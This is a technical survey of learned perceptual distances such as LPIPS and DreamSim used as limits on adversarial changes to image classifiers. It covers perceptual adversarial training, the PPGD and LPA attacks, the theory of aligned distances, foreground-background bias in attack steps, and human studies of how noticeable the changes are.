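# LPIPS and other learned perceptual distances as limits on adversarial image changes, and their foreground and background biases

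## Perturbation sets, pixel norms and the LPIPS distance

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture a label such as "dog" or "stop sign". An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. Small changes to a picture of a dog, for instance, can make a classifier return another label when people still see a dog. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits the term to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, one of two groups that worked out in 2013 how to find such inputs by gradient-based optimisation.

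An adversarial change must leave the right answer unchanged. If an attacker could alter an image without limit, they could turn a dog into a cat, and a classifier that answered "cat" would be correct. Researchers therefore need a rule for which changes are allowed. The usual rule limits how far the raw pixel values may move. Since 2019 some researchers have instead limited a learned perceptual distance, which they compute from the internal activations of a trained image network and which should be small when two images look alike. The best known is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). Its inventors built it to compare patches of distorted photographs, and it is not obvious that it also works well as a limit on adversarial changes.

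### Attack and training as one problem

The set of altered versions of an image that an attacker may use is the perturbation set, or threat model. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, write it as S(x) and describe it informally as the examples that count as equivalent to x. An attack on a classifier h is then a search through that set for the image x′ with the highest loss, where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets further from the true label y:

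$$\max_{x' \in S(x)} \ell(h(x'), y)$$

Adversarial training means training a model on attacked versions of its training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work follows. With θ for the model's parameters, D for the distribution of images and labels, δ for the change to the image and S for the changes that the rule allows, the aim is

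$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The formula's inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed change to each image that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the parameters to make that worst-case loss as small as possible. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss and moves the image back into the allowed set if the step has left it.

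If training could bring the worst-case loss close to zero, no allowed change would fool the model. In practice, Mądry and colleagues' model for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, kept only 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks. NIST still lists adversarial training among the most promising defences, though it reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Even a perfect solution would guarantee nothing about images outside S. Mądry and colleagues wanted S to capture perceptual similarity, but they used a simple limit on changes to pixel values and called better notions of similarity an important direction for future research.

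### What pixel norms measure

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 numbers that researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. A pixel norm measures the size of the difference between the original list and the altered one. The L2 norm squares the differences between corresponding numbers, adds them up and takes the square root. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute difference. The perturbation set is then a ball containing every image whose distance from the original is at most some radius ε.

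Typical radii are small. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020), which brought LPIPS into adversarial training, tested CIFAR-10 classifiers against L-infinity attacks with a radius of 8/255 and L2 attacks with a radius of 1. The L-infinity limit lets an attacker change every colour value, but each by no more than about 3% of its range. The L2 limit lets an attacker spread small changes across the image or concentrate the change in one place, for instance by moving one colour value of one pixel from 0 to 1.

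If a CIFAR-sized image with a black left half and a white right half is shifted one pixel to the right, one column of 32 pixels turns from white to black and nothing else changes. Each of the column's 96 colour values changes by 1, so the L2 distance is the square root of 96, or about 9.8, almost ten times the usual limit. The L-infinity distance is 1, which is the maximum possible and about 32 times the usual limit.

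A ball wide enough to include the shift also includes obvious changes to the image. With an L2 radius of 9.8, an attacker can flip any 32 pixels between black and white, which is enough to write a legible numeral across the picture. An L-infinity ball of radius 1 contains every possible image.

In *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, Ghildyal and Liu (2022) showed participants pairs of 256-pixel-wide crops side by side and asked whether the two were the same. Participants called 80.7% of the pairs with a one-pixel shift the same, compared with 93.3% of identical pairs and 56% of pairs with a two-pixel shift. A one-pixel shift is therefore sometimes visible, at least to people looking for it, as these participants had been told that some pairs might contain a shift. Even so, they noticed it much less often than pixel norms would suggest.

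A change can also look large to people but be small in a pixel norm. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), who introduced LPIPS in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, give blur as the well-known example, because it greatly changes how a picture looks but produces a rather small L2 distance. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds that removing a few important edges or corners can alter what people see, though the change is small in any pixel norm.

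Kettunen, Härkönen and Lehtinen (2019), in *E-LPIPS*, set two conditions for a metric to match human vision. The distance must be large when people see a large difference, and small when they find the images similar. We call a breach of the first condition a too-wide failure, because the metric's ball then includes images that people see as clearly different. We call a breach of the second a too-narrow failure, because the ball then leaves out images that people can hardly tell from the original. The pixel norms have a too-narrow failure on the shifted image and a too-wide failure on the blurred one.

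Pixel norms are popular more out of habit than because of evidence. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms in their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that pixel norms match human perception well. In the paper's own behavioural study, no pixel norm fitted human perception. Neither did the alternatives it tested, including a distance between deep-network representations, so replacing pixels with a network's activations is not enough by itself. *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019) used LPIPS and an older hand-designed similarity index to define a threat model that could include small rotations and other spatial changes.

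### How LPIPS works

LPIPS starts from a network, called the backbone, that was already trained for another task, usually classifying photographs. Zhang and colleagues tried AlexNet, VGG and the very small SqueezeNet. To compare two images, LPIPS runs both through the same backbone and records the activations at several layers (five for AlexNet and VGG).

The activations of a layer form a grid. Each position corresponds to a region of the image and holds one number per channel. A channel is the response of one filter, for instance to an edge at a certain angle. For an image 224 pixels wide, AlexNet's first layer has 55 by 55 positions with 64 channels each. Its last convolutional layer has 13 by 13 positions with 256 channels each, and each position depends on a much larger region of the image.

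At every position LPIPS divides the list of channel values by its own length, so that the list becomes a vector of length 1. What remains is the pattern of responses at that spot, without their overall strength. Next it multiplies each channel by a fixed weight, subtracts one image's vector from the other's, and squares and adds up the differences. That gives one number per position. LPIPS averages these numbers over all positions in the layer and then sums the averages over the layers:

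$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\| w_l\odot\left(\hat y^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat y^{\,l}_{0hw}\right)\right\|_2^2$$

Here ŷ and ŷ₀ are the normalised activations of the two images, H and W are the height and width of the grid at layer l, the vector wₗ holds that layer's channel weights, and ⊙ means multiplication channel by channel. Despite the word "similarity" in its name, LPIPS is a distance, so a higher score means a bigger difference, according to the package's PyPI page.

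The weights are learned from human choices. In a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) test, Zhang and colleagues showed people a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. In the most common variant of LPIPS, the backbone stays frozen and training adjusts only the channel weights (1,152 for AlexNet and 1,472 for VGG) until the two distances predict people's choices as well as they can. The weights can't be negative, because a larger difference in a feature should never bring two images closer together. With AlexNet, about half of the weights ended up at exactly zero, including 79.7% of those in the first layer but only 27.7% of those in the fifth, so the trained metric ignores most of the backbone's simplest filters.

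These weights apply to channels, while the factor in front of the inner sum is the same for every position in a layer, so a spot on the dog's face and a spot on the lawn behind it have equal formal weight. If an attacker changes a tenth of the positions in a layer, each by a squared difference of 1, and leaves the rest alone, the layer contributes 0.1 to the distance, whether those positions cover the whole dog or a strip of grass. An object that fills little of the frame can therefore contribute only a little to the average.

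Even though all positions have equal formal weight, the same pixel change can increase the distance more at some positions than at others. The increase depends on how far the change moves the activations, which varies with what is in the picture.

LPIPS is also somewhat sensitive to shifts, though less so than L2 distance. Ghildyal and Liu took the validation triplets of Zhang and colleagues, moved both distorted images sideways by one pixel but not the original, and counted how often a metric's ranking of the two changed. On patches 64 pixels wide, the ranking flipped in 12.27% of cases with L2 distance and 6.79% with LPIPS using AlexNet. On 256-pixel images the gap was smaller, with rates of 3.59% and 2.81%.

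### Two conventions and one threshold

Laidlaw and colleagues replaced the pixel norm with LPIPS. Their perturbation set is an LPIPS ball, which contains all images within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original. Their Perceptual Adversarial Training (PAT) uses this ball as the allowed set in the min-max problem above. They developed two attacks to search the ball, Perceptual Projected Gradient Descent (PPGD) and the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA).

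Their LPIPS is not quite the one in the formula above. They drop the learned weights, which spares them the need for human judgements. They divide each layer's normalised activations by the square root of the number of positions, string all the layers together into one long vector φ(x), and take the ordinary length of the difference:

$$d(x_1,x_2)=\left\|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\right\|_2$$

Squaring the distance used by Laidlaw and colleagues gives the formula of Zhang and colleagues with every weight set to 1. The unweighted versions of the two distances therefore rank image pairs in the same order but give them different values. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and colleagues limited PPGD and LPA to a distance of 0.5, which is 0.25 on the squared scale. Applying the 0.5 limit to the squared distance would allow attacks up to 0.71 on the unsquared scale.

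The squared difference between two vectors of length 1 is 2 − 2cos α, where α is the angle between them. If the change is spread evenly over five layers and all positions, a bound of 0.5 on the unsquared distance lets each activation vector turn by about 13 degrees, while the same bound on the squared distance allows about 18 degrees. Doubling the difference in activations doubles the unsquared distance and quadruples the squared one.

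When the learned weights are restored, no conversion exists, because the result depends on which channels the change affects. The distance also depends on the backbone. Laidlaw and colleagues sometimes computed it with a separate AlexNet and sometimes with the classifier they were training. In the second case, the ball changes shape during training. An LPIPS threshold means little unless the reader knows the backbone, the weights, and whether the distance is squared.

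Newer metrics compare whole images rather than grids of local activations. *DreamSim* (Fu, Tamir et al., 2023) joins the embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise an entire image) from the large vision models DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP. It fine-tunes the combination on about 20,000 image triplets for which people agreed which of two variants was closer to a reference. Its distance between two images is the cosine distance between their joined embeddings, so it does not average over positions.

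To limit attacks, any of these distances must do more than rank two distortions of the same patch in the order people would. A ball has one radius, so the same distance must correspond to roughly the same visible change for a blur, a shift or a change of colour, in a portrait or a landscape. The questions are whether the metric matches what people notice, whether it still does when an attacker searches for images where it fails, and whether it treats all parts of the image alike or assigns a smaller distance to changes in the background, such as a lawn, than to comparable changes in the foreground, such as a dog.

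## Theory: what a distance must do to limit an attack, and how LPIPS steers one

If a metric used to limit an attack allows too many image changes or too few, it distorts both the measurement of a classifier's robustness and any training meant to improve it.

Suppose an attack may use any image in a ball of radius ε around a photograph of a dog. If the ball is too wide, it may contain a picture that people would call a cat. An evaluation that still expects "dog" then counts the correct answer "cat" as an error, so it understates the classifier's robustness. Adversarial training on the same ball teaches the model to label the cat "dog". If the ball is too narrow, it leaves out some harmless alterations of the photograph, so the evaluation overstates robustness and the model never trains on those alterations.

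Wong and Kolter proposed a formal check for the too-narrow failure, called the necessary subset property. Given a real altered image, such as the same scene in different light, the perturbation set should contain some image within a small error of it. The check does not detect the too-wide failure, since a set containing every possible image would satisfy it.

A visible change to an image need not change its correct label. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after someone adds a sticker to its collar. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) therefore call a change safe if it preserves the true label and unsafe if it alters it. They changed a photograph of rose hips in four ways, each with an L-infinity size of 240/255. Gaussian noise, motion blur and a shift in colour saturation left the fruit recognisable, while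 the fourth change produced a picture of another class. An L-infinity limit allows all four changes if it is at least 240/255 and forbids all four if it is smaller, so it cannot separate the safe changes from the unsafe one.

### Sensitivity and invariance

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that when the distance does not fit the task, training cannot remove both of two faults in a classifier. The first is excessive sensitivity, where a small change to the image alters the classifier's answer but not the true label, and the second is excessive invariance, where a small change alters the true label but not the answer.

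They write O(x) for the true label of x, meaning the label that people would give it. A distance is aligned with O if, for any image x of class y, any x₁ that is also of class y and any x₂ that is not,

$$\text{dist}(x,x_1)<\text{dist}(x,x_2)$$

Let ε\*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true label. If the distance is misaligned at x, some image with the same label as x lies at least as far away as some image with a different label. A model trained on a ball of radius ε\*(x) or less may misclassify the distant same-label image. With a larger radius, the ball contains an image with a different label, and a model that gives x's label to everything in the ball must misclassify that image.

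The experiments used MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits. For each test digit, a program looked for a similar training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and changed the test digit to look more like it, within the limit. Forty people then labelled the results. With an L-infinity limit of 0.4, at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label for 37 of 100 digits. When one of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand under the same limit, 88% of them reached that level of agreement on a new label.

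These digits defeated a published classifier mathematically proven to have at least 87% accuracy under any change within that limit. On the 100 automatically altered digits, its answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but the labellers' answers only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited digits, it agreed with the labellers 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed the original labels on images whose correct label had changed. Defended models also did worse than an ordinary undefended network. On the altered digits that people had relabelled, the undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 8% for a model known for its resistance to L-infinity attacks.

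An L-infinity limit of 0.4 is far larger than the limits commonly used on photographs, so the MNIST figures do not carry over directly, but the same problem occurs there. Tramèr and colleagues report that *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) showed that L-infinity changes of 25/255 can reliably fool human labellers on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues also replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, with a change of L2 size 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. They add that this will happen in any dataset with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small L2 change.

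LPIPS has the same weakness, because it averages over positions. AlexNet's activations are never negative at the layers LPIPS compares, so the squared difference between two normalised activation vectors is at most 2. If replacing an object changes the activations at a fraction p of the positions in each of the five layers, the squared, unweighted distance is at most 10p. Laidlaw and colleagues' usual limit of 0.5, or 0.25 when squared, therefore permits any change to the object if p is 2.5% or less. Such an object would have to be very small, because each position in the deeper layers depends on a large region of the image, so replacing the object also changes the activations around it.

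### How hard is an aligned distance to build?

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With such a distance, we could classify images by collecting one labelled example per class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example. The label would always be right, because an aligned distance by definition puts the example from the image's own class nearer than all the others. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives us an aligned distance if we set the distance to 0 for two images of the same class and 1 otherwise.

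The result holds, although the published proof contains a small error. The proof uses limits of sequences of images, and the conclusion that images of the same class are still strictly nearer in the limit than those of other classes is wrong, because the two limits can be equal. The nearest-picture classifier does not need that step, since the definition already gives a strict inequality for any two particular images.

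A more serious weakness is that the definition is too strict. Every picture of a dog must be closer to every other picture of a dog than to anything else. If a dog is turned into a cat by tiny steps, two almost identical images somewhere along the way will fall on either side of the line between "dog" and "not a dog". The distance between them would have to exceed the distance from the first to every other dog picture. No distance that varies gradually with the pixel values can satisfy this requirement. Both LPIPS and the pixel norms therefore fail the definition, so it can't be used to choose between them.

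To limit an attack, a distance only needs a radius around each image that is small enough to keep the true label the same and large enough to include the harmless changes that matter. The trade-off argument is also weaker when the distant same-label image is a photograph of a different dog, because misclassifying it is an ordinary mistake and not a failure under attack, but it does have force when the distant image is a harmless alteration of the original, such as a shifted copy. The case against pixel norms therefore rests more on examples like the shifted copy and on the MNIST results than on the theorem.

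Muthukumar and colleagues' own measure, Projected Displacement, shows how far the weaker requirement can be met. They call a direction u unsafe at x if moving far enough along it changes the true label, and write g\*(x,u) for the distance to the first such change. The threat of a change δ is its largest component along any unsafe direction, as a fraction of that distance:

$$d^{*}(x,\delta)=\sup_{u\ \text{unsafe}}\frac{\max(\langle\delta,u\rangle,0)}{g^{*}(x,u)}$$

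Unlike a pixel norm, this threat depends on the direction of the change and on the image. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that no change with a threat of 1 or less alters the true label. But calculating the threat exactly requires already knowing the true label of every image, as Tramèr and colleagues' theorem would lead one to expect.

The practical version replaces the true labelling with training data. It uses the directions from x to 50 representative images from each of the other classes, and assumes the label changes halfway to each image. Muthukumar and colleagues tested it on ImageNet. Their safe changes were 150 kinds and strengths of corruption, such as blur, noise and compression, and their unsafe changes replaced an image with one from a different class. Any L-infinity limit that excluded the replacements also excluded several of the corruptions. With either Projected Displacement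 or DreamSim, a limit could exclude the replacements and still allow most of the corruptions.

Swapping the whole picture is an easy test, however. The practical version of the measure would almost certainly class the pineapple as a safe change to the goldfinch. In that version, the threat of a change is at most its L2 size divided by half the distance to the nearest stored image of another class. The pineapple's change has an L2 size of 19, so its threat could reach 1 only if such an image lay within an L2 distance of 38. Two images 224 pixels wide are 39 apart if their colour values typically differ by 0.1, and unrelated photographs usually differ by more.

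*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (2022) tests LPIPS in classifiers that assign an image to the class of the nearest prototype in the space of LPIPS features. Unweighted LPIPS is ordinary straight-line distance in that space, so if an image is clearly nearer to one prototype than to any prototype of another class, it can be proved that no change within some LPIPS distance alters the answer. With an aligned distance, any one picture per class would serve as a prototype, but this method has to train its prototypes. As with the certified MNIST classifier and its L-infinity ball, the guarantee is also only as good as the LPIPS ball it covers.

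Although a perfect distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier, a rough one is possible, because good classifiers exist and LPIPS is built from one. But an attacker searches for the images on which the rough version fails, and Kettunen and colleagues showed that the networks inside LPIPS are open to the same kinds of attack as other classifiers.

### The neural perceptual threat model

Laidlaw and colleagues start from an ideal distance d\*, which measures how different two images look to people, and a threshold ε\* below which people cannot tell them apart. (This differs from Tramèr and colleagues' ε\*(x), which concerns the true label.) The perceptual threat model consists of all changes below this threshold. It excludes visible changes such as a printed patch, even when they don't change the true class.

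Nobody can compute d\*, so Laidlaw and colleagues put LPIPS in its place and call the result the neural perceptual threat model. For a classifier f and an image x with label y, an adversarial example is any image x′ for which

$$f(x')\neq y\quad\text{and}\quad d(x,x')=\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2\le\epsilon$$

where φ(x) is the vector of normalised activations. This involves two approximations. LPIPS stands in for human perception, and one radius ε stands in for a threshold that, as Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge, may vary from image to image.

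Laidlaw and colleagues call an attack self-bounded when it computes LPIPS distance from the classifier's own activations, and externally bounded when it uses a separate network, usually AlexNet. They evaluate classifiers with externally bounded attacks because a self-bounded attack uses a different ball for each classifier. A classifier whose activations react strongly to tiny image changes would get a very small ball, and could look robust for that reason alone.

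The choice makes a large difference. Laidlaw and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50, a standard image network they had trained with PAT on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Under their stronger attack, LPA, the network's accuracy was 53.8% when the attack was self-bounded and 2.4% when AlexNet set the bound. They used a radius of 0.25 for the self-bounded attack and 0.5 for the AlexNet-bounded one, since distances from AlexNet tend to be about twice as large. The accuracies probably differ because a self-bounded attack must change the classifier's answer while keeping the classifier's own activations nearly the same, whereas an externally bounded attack can use changes that affect the classifier but barely affect AlexNet.

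### Searching the LPIPS ball

Both attacks are designed to raise a margin loss, the classifier's highest score for a wrong class minus its score for the right one. The classifier is wrong when this loss is positive. With an L2 limit, the best small step follows the gradient g of the loss, which lists how fast the loss rises with each pixel value. With an L-infinity limit, the best step changes every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. LPIPS has no such simple rule because a network defines the distance.

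PPGD begins by treating the network as linear near the current image. Let J be the Jacobian of φ, the matrix that records how fast each activation changes with each pixel value. A small step δ then raises the loss by about gᵀδ and moves the image an LPIPS distance of about ‖Jδ‖. For a step of length η, the problem is

$$\max_{\delta}\; g^{\top}\delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|J\delta\|_2\le\eta$$

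At the best step, the gradient of the gain must point the same way as the gradient of the constraint, which means that JᵀJδ is a multiple of g. Solving for δ, and scaling the answer so that the step has length η, gives the closed form

$$\delta^{*}=\eta\,\frac{(J^{\top}J)^{-1}g}{\|(J^{+})^{\top}g\|_2}$$

where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse of J, a generalised inverse for matrices that are not square. The denominator only sets the length of the step. Its direction comes from (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, the loss gradient multiplied by the inverse of the metric's sensitivity.

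A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so JᵀJ would have more than 22 billion entries. PPGD avoids writing out this matrix by solving JᵀJδ = g with the conjugate gradient method, which needs only the product of JᵀJ with one vector at each step. To get Jv, the attack shifts the image values slightly in the direction v and measures how the activations change. It then multiplies the result by Jᵀ using backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients in a network. Laidlaw and colleagues stop the conjugate gradient method after five iterations.

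Five iterations can only roughly approximate the inverse. Kettunen and colleagues examined how fast LPIPS grows around ten images for small changes in different directions. On images 64 pixels wide, the curvature in the most sensitive direction was on average about 112 million times that in the least sensitive one, so at the same LPIPS distance, a small change could be about 10,000 times as large in the least sensitive direction. An exact inverse would magnify any part of the gradient that lies along directions in which LPIPS barely changes, but five iterations will capture little of that magnification. PPGD therefore probably exploits these directions less than its formula suggests.

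If a step moves the image outside the LPIPS ball, PPGD has to bring it back. The ball is not convex (a straight line between two allowed images can pass outside it), so finding the nearest allowed image exactly is hard. PPGD instead uses Newton's method, moving the image in the direction that reduces the distance fastest until it is back inside. This usually takes two or three rounds.

LPA avoids most of this machinery. It replaces the hard limit with a penalty and maximises

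$$\mathcal{L}(f(x'),y)-\lambda\max\left(0,\|\phi(x')-\phi(x)\|_2-\epsilon\right)$$

The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows in proportion to the excess distance outside it. LPA follows the gradient of this expression in steps whose LPIPS length shrinks from ε to ε/10. The weight λ starts at 0.01, and if the result lies outside the ball, LPA multiplies λ by ten and repeats the search. It makes five rounds in all, so λ can rise to 100, and then projects the final image into the ball if necessary. Fast-LPA, a faster variant for training, raises λ from 1 to 10 in a single round and skips the projection, so some of its images exceed the limit.

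*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) independently compared these attacks with a general-purpose solver for constrained problems. Each method attacked a PAT-trained classifier on the whole ImageNet-100 validation set, with an LPIPS limit of 0.5. An attack succeeded if it produced an image within the limit that the classifier got wrong.

| Attack (margin loss) | Success | Results outside the limit |
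|---|---|---|
| PPGD | 38.5% | 0% |
| Fast-LPA | 56.8% | 41.6% |
| LPA | 97.0% | 0% |
| General solver | 100% | 0% |

A researcher who used only PPGD would have considerably overestimated this classifier's robustness. With the margin loss, LPA came close to the general solver. With cross-entropy, another common loss, LPA's success rate fell to 80.5%, against 93.6% for the solver.

The same paper searched for the smallest LPIPS distance at which the classifier fails. That distance was far below 0.5 on all 85 images tested, and the paper concludes that 0.5 is too large a limit. This does not follow, because a limit is too large only if it allows images that people would see as different or label differently. The smallest successful distance instead shows how weak the classifier is.

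### Where the change goes

The closed-form step also determines which parts of the image an attack changes most. Take an image with a foreground object and a background, and suppose that JᵀJ is diagonal, so that each pixel adds to the squared distance separately. Let its entries be 4 for foreground pixels and 1 for background pixels. (These weights measure sensitivity to pixel changes and are separate from the channel weights in the LPIPS formula.) The same pixel change then adds four times as much to the squared distance in the foreground as in the background. For pixel i, with gradient gᵢ and weight wᵢ, the closed form reduces to

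$$\delta_i\;\propto\;\frac{g_i}{w_i}$$

If the loss gradient is 1 everywhere, the metric's step changes foreground pixels by 1/4 of a unit and background pixels by 1, while an L2 attack would change both equally. When the two regions are the same size, the metric's step raises the loss 25% more than an even spread at the same distance, so favouring the background makes the attack stronger. If the gradient is instead 4 in the foreground and 1 in the background, as it might be if the classifier relies mainly on the object, the metric's step changes both regions equally, while an L2 attack changes the foreground four times as much as the background.

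| Loss gradient, foreground : background | L2 step | L-infinity step | Step with metric weights 4 : 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 4 |
| 4 : 1 | 4 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |

The foreground-to-background ratio, or F2B, is the average change per foreground pixel divided by the average change per background pixel. In both rows, the metric's F2B is a quarter of the L2 attack's. In the second row, the background never receives more change than the foreground, but the metric still shifts change towards the background as strongly as in the first. An F2B of 1 or more therefore does not show that a metric is neutral. Isolating the metric's effect requires comparing its F2B with that of an L2 attack on the same classifier and images. An L-infinity attack is a poor baseline because its first step gives a ratio of 1 whatever the gradient.

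The formula for a single pixel does not include the object's size, so a small object has a lower F2B than a large one only if the gradient or the sensitivity also differs.

Theory alone cannot establish whether LPIPS is more sensitive in the foreground. An object with sharp edges and distinctive parts may move the activations more than a blurred lawn does. But LPIPS divides each activation vector by its length, so the same absolute change turns the normalised vector further where the activations are weak, as they may be over a plain wall or a clear sky. Altering a smooth background could therefore increase the LPIPS distance more than altering the object. Only measured F2B ratios can show which effect is larger.

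Giving the background a low weight would not always be a fault. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* criticises pixel norms for treating all pixels the same, when those on edges or in salient regions matter more. A metric that addressed this would give the foreground a higher weight and so steer attacks away from it. Its limit would be too wide only if people readily see the background changes it allows. Background changes seldom alter the correct label, which is an advantage in an evaluation. In training, steering attacks to the background may be a drawback, because the model gets less practice with changes to the object itself.

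LPA has the same tendency, though it never computes the inverse. Inside the ball it follows the plain loss gradient, as an L2 attack does. Outside, the penalty pulls the image back most strongly where the metric is most sensitive. If the search settles there, the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel, which for small changes again makes δ proportional to (JᵀJ)⁻¹g. The Newton projection has a similar effect. In the example, if both regions have changed equally, it removes four times as much change from the foreground as from the background. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried a simpler projection that moves the image straight back towards the original. This shrinks all changes by the same factor, so the F2B stays the same.

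The closed form describes one small step, so it may not predict the result of a complete attack. When the limit is much larger than the smallest distance at which an attack can succeed, many images within the limit fool the classifier, and the metric alone does not determine which one an attack returns. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* found that with pixel norms, different solvers and losses produced visibly different patterns of change under the same limit, some concentrated on a few pixels and others spread widely. Two LPIPS attacks with the same radius could likewise have different F2B ratios.

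## Human studies: does LPIPS track what people notice?

Most of the human judgments behind LPIPS come from forced-choice tests, in which people rank two distorted patches. An attack limit requires a threshold below which people find changes hard to see, and rankings alone don't provide one.

### Ranking distorted patches

Zhang and colleagues collected about 484,000 of these forced-choice judgments in a dataset called BAPPS (Berkeley-Adobe Perceptual Patch Similarity). The distortions included noise, blur, small warps and the output of real programs that sharpen or colour pictures. They used small patches partly to keep people's attention on low-level appearance rather than on what the picture shows.

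Five people judged each test triplet (an original patch and two distorted versions), and a metric's score was the share who agreed with it. If four chose the first version, a metric that also chose it scored 80% on that triplet. Without learned weights, distances from AlexNet, SqueezeNet and VGG averaged 68.9%, 68.6% and 67.0%. L2 distance scored 63.2%, and SSIM (the structural similarity index, an older metric that compares local brightness, contrast and structure) scored 63.1%. Kettunen and colleagues measured 68.65% for VGG and 70.07% for SqueezeNet with learned weights.

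Zhang and colleagues put the human score at 73.9%, but this is neither a ceiling nor the rate at which people side with the majority. If a fraction p of the judgments on a triplet favour one patch, they give a person an expected score of

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

When people split four to one over which patch is closer to the reference, the human score is 68%, while a metric that picked the more popular patch would score 80%. The human average is 73.9% with five judgments per triplet, so a metric that always picked the more popular patch would score between about 78% and 84%.

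The formula also counts each judgment as agreeing with itself. Removing these self-matches lowers the human score to (5 × 0.739 − 1)/4, or about 67%, which is how often two different people agreed. AlexNet's 68.9% is slightly higher, so on this test the metric predicts a person's choice about as well as another person would.

That is a good result for ranking, but it is little evidence that one threshold would work for all images, because the test only compares two distances from the same original. A metric could give distances ten times as large for portraits as for landscapes and get the same score, even though no single threshold would suit both.

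The learned weights add little on the output of real image-processing programs, where they raised the scores of SqueezeNet, AlexNet and VGG by 1.1, 0.3 and 1.5 percentage points. The unweighted version that Laidlaw and colleagues use therefore scores almost as well here. Retraining the whole network on human choices made it worse at judging these programs. Better classifiers are not reliably better metrics. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between networks' forced-choice scores and their classification scores, but *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites later work by Kumar and colleagues in which the relationship can be negative.

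A smaller part of BAPPS tests whether people notice a distortion, which is closer to what a limit on adversarial changes needs. People saw a patch and a distorted version of it for one second each, a quarter of a second apart, and said whether the two were the same. They answered "same" for 27.9% of the distorted patches. A metric does well on this test if it gives the smallest distances to the pairs that people confuse, across many different originals. Methods that did well on the forced-choice test tended to do well on this one too, with a correlation of 0.928. That correlation compares methods with one another and does not measure how accurately any of them predicts what people notice.

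### Noticing adversarial changes

Laidlaw and colleagues ran the same test, with the same timings, on whole adversarial images. Each pair was a photograph from ImageNet-100 and a version of it altered by an attack on a classifier trained to resist that attack.

The study covered seven attacks at three strengths each. Two used L2 and L-infinity limits, one altered the image's JPEG compression data, one shifted parts of the image slightly and one changed its colours. The other two were PPGD and LPA. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, made about 14,000 judgments on 2,800 pairs, or about five per pair. They called only 4.1% of identical pairs different. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that this false-alarm rate was at least 12% in the BAPPS version of the test.

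Laidlaw and colleagues define an attack's perceptibility as the share of "different" answers. This share had a correlation of 0.94 with the mean LPIPS distance of the attack's images when LPIPS used AlexNet activations. An ordinary ResNet-50 did almost as well, and even an untrained network tracked people's answers better than L2 distance did.

The 0.94 correlation is computed across averages, one for each attack at each strength, and averaging hides errors on single images. Suppose, as an invented example, that LPIPS correctly predicts the average perceptibility of each of the 21 groups, that these averages typically differ from their overall mean by 10 percentage points, and that single pairs typically miss the prediction by 20 points. The correlation over single pairs is then 10/√(10² + 20²), or about 0.45. With about 133 pairs in each group, averaging shrinks the typical error to under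 2 points, and the correlation rises to 0.99. A correlation of 0.94 across groups is therefore compatible with a much weaker one across single images, which are what an attack limit applies to.

Some of the correlation also comes from testing each attack at three strengths, because a stronger attack is usually easier to see and further from the original by almost any measure. L2 distance had the same advantage and still had a lower correlation, so the comparison between the two metrics is more informative than the 0.94 itself. It suggests that LPIPS puts quite different kinds of change on a roughly common scale, at least on average. Perceptual Adversarial Training depends on this property because it uses one LPIPS radius to prepare a classifier for many types of attack.

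The study does not show that every image inside an LPIPS ball looks like the original. Five of the seven attacks did not use LPIPS. The other two, PPGD and LPA, searched the LPIPS ball, which makes them a harder test, but they searched for images that fool the classifier. Neither was designed to find changes that people would notice but that have a small LPIPS distance. Attacks on the metric itself do search for such changes.

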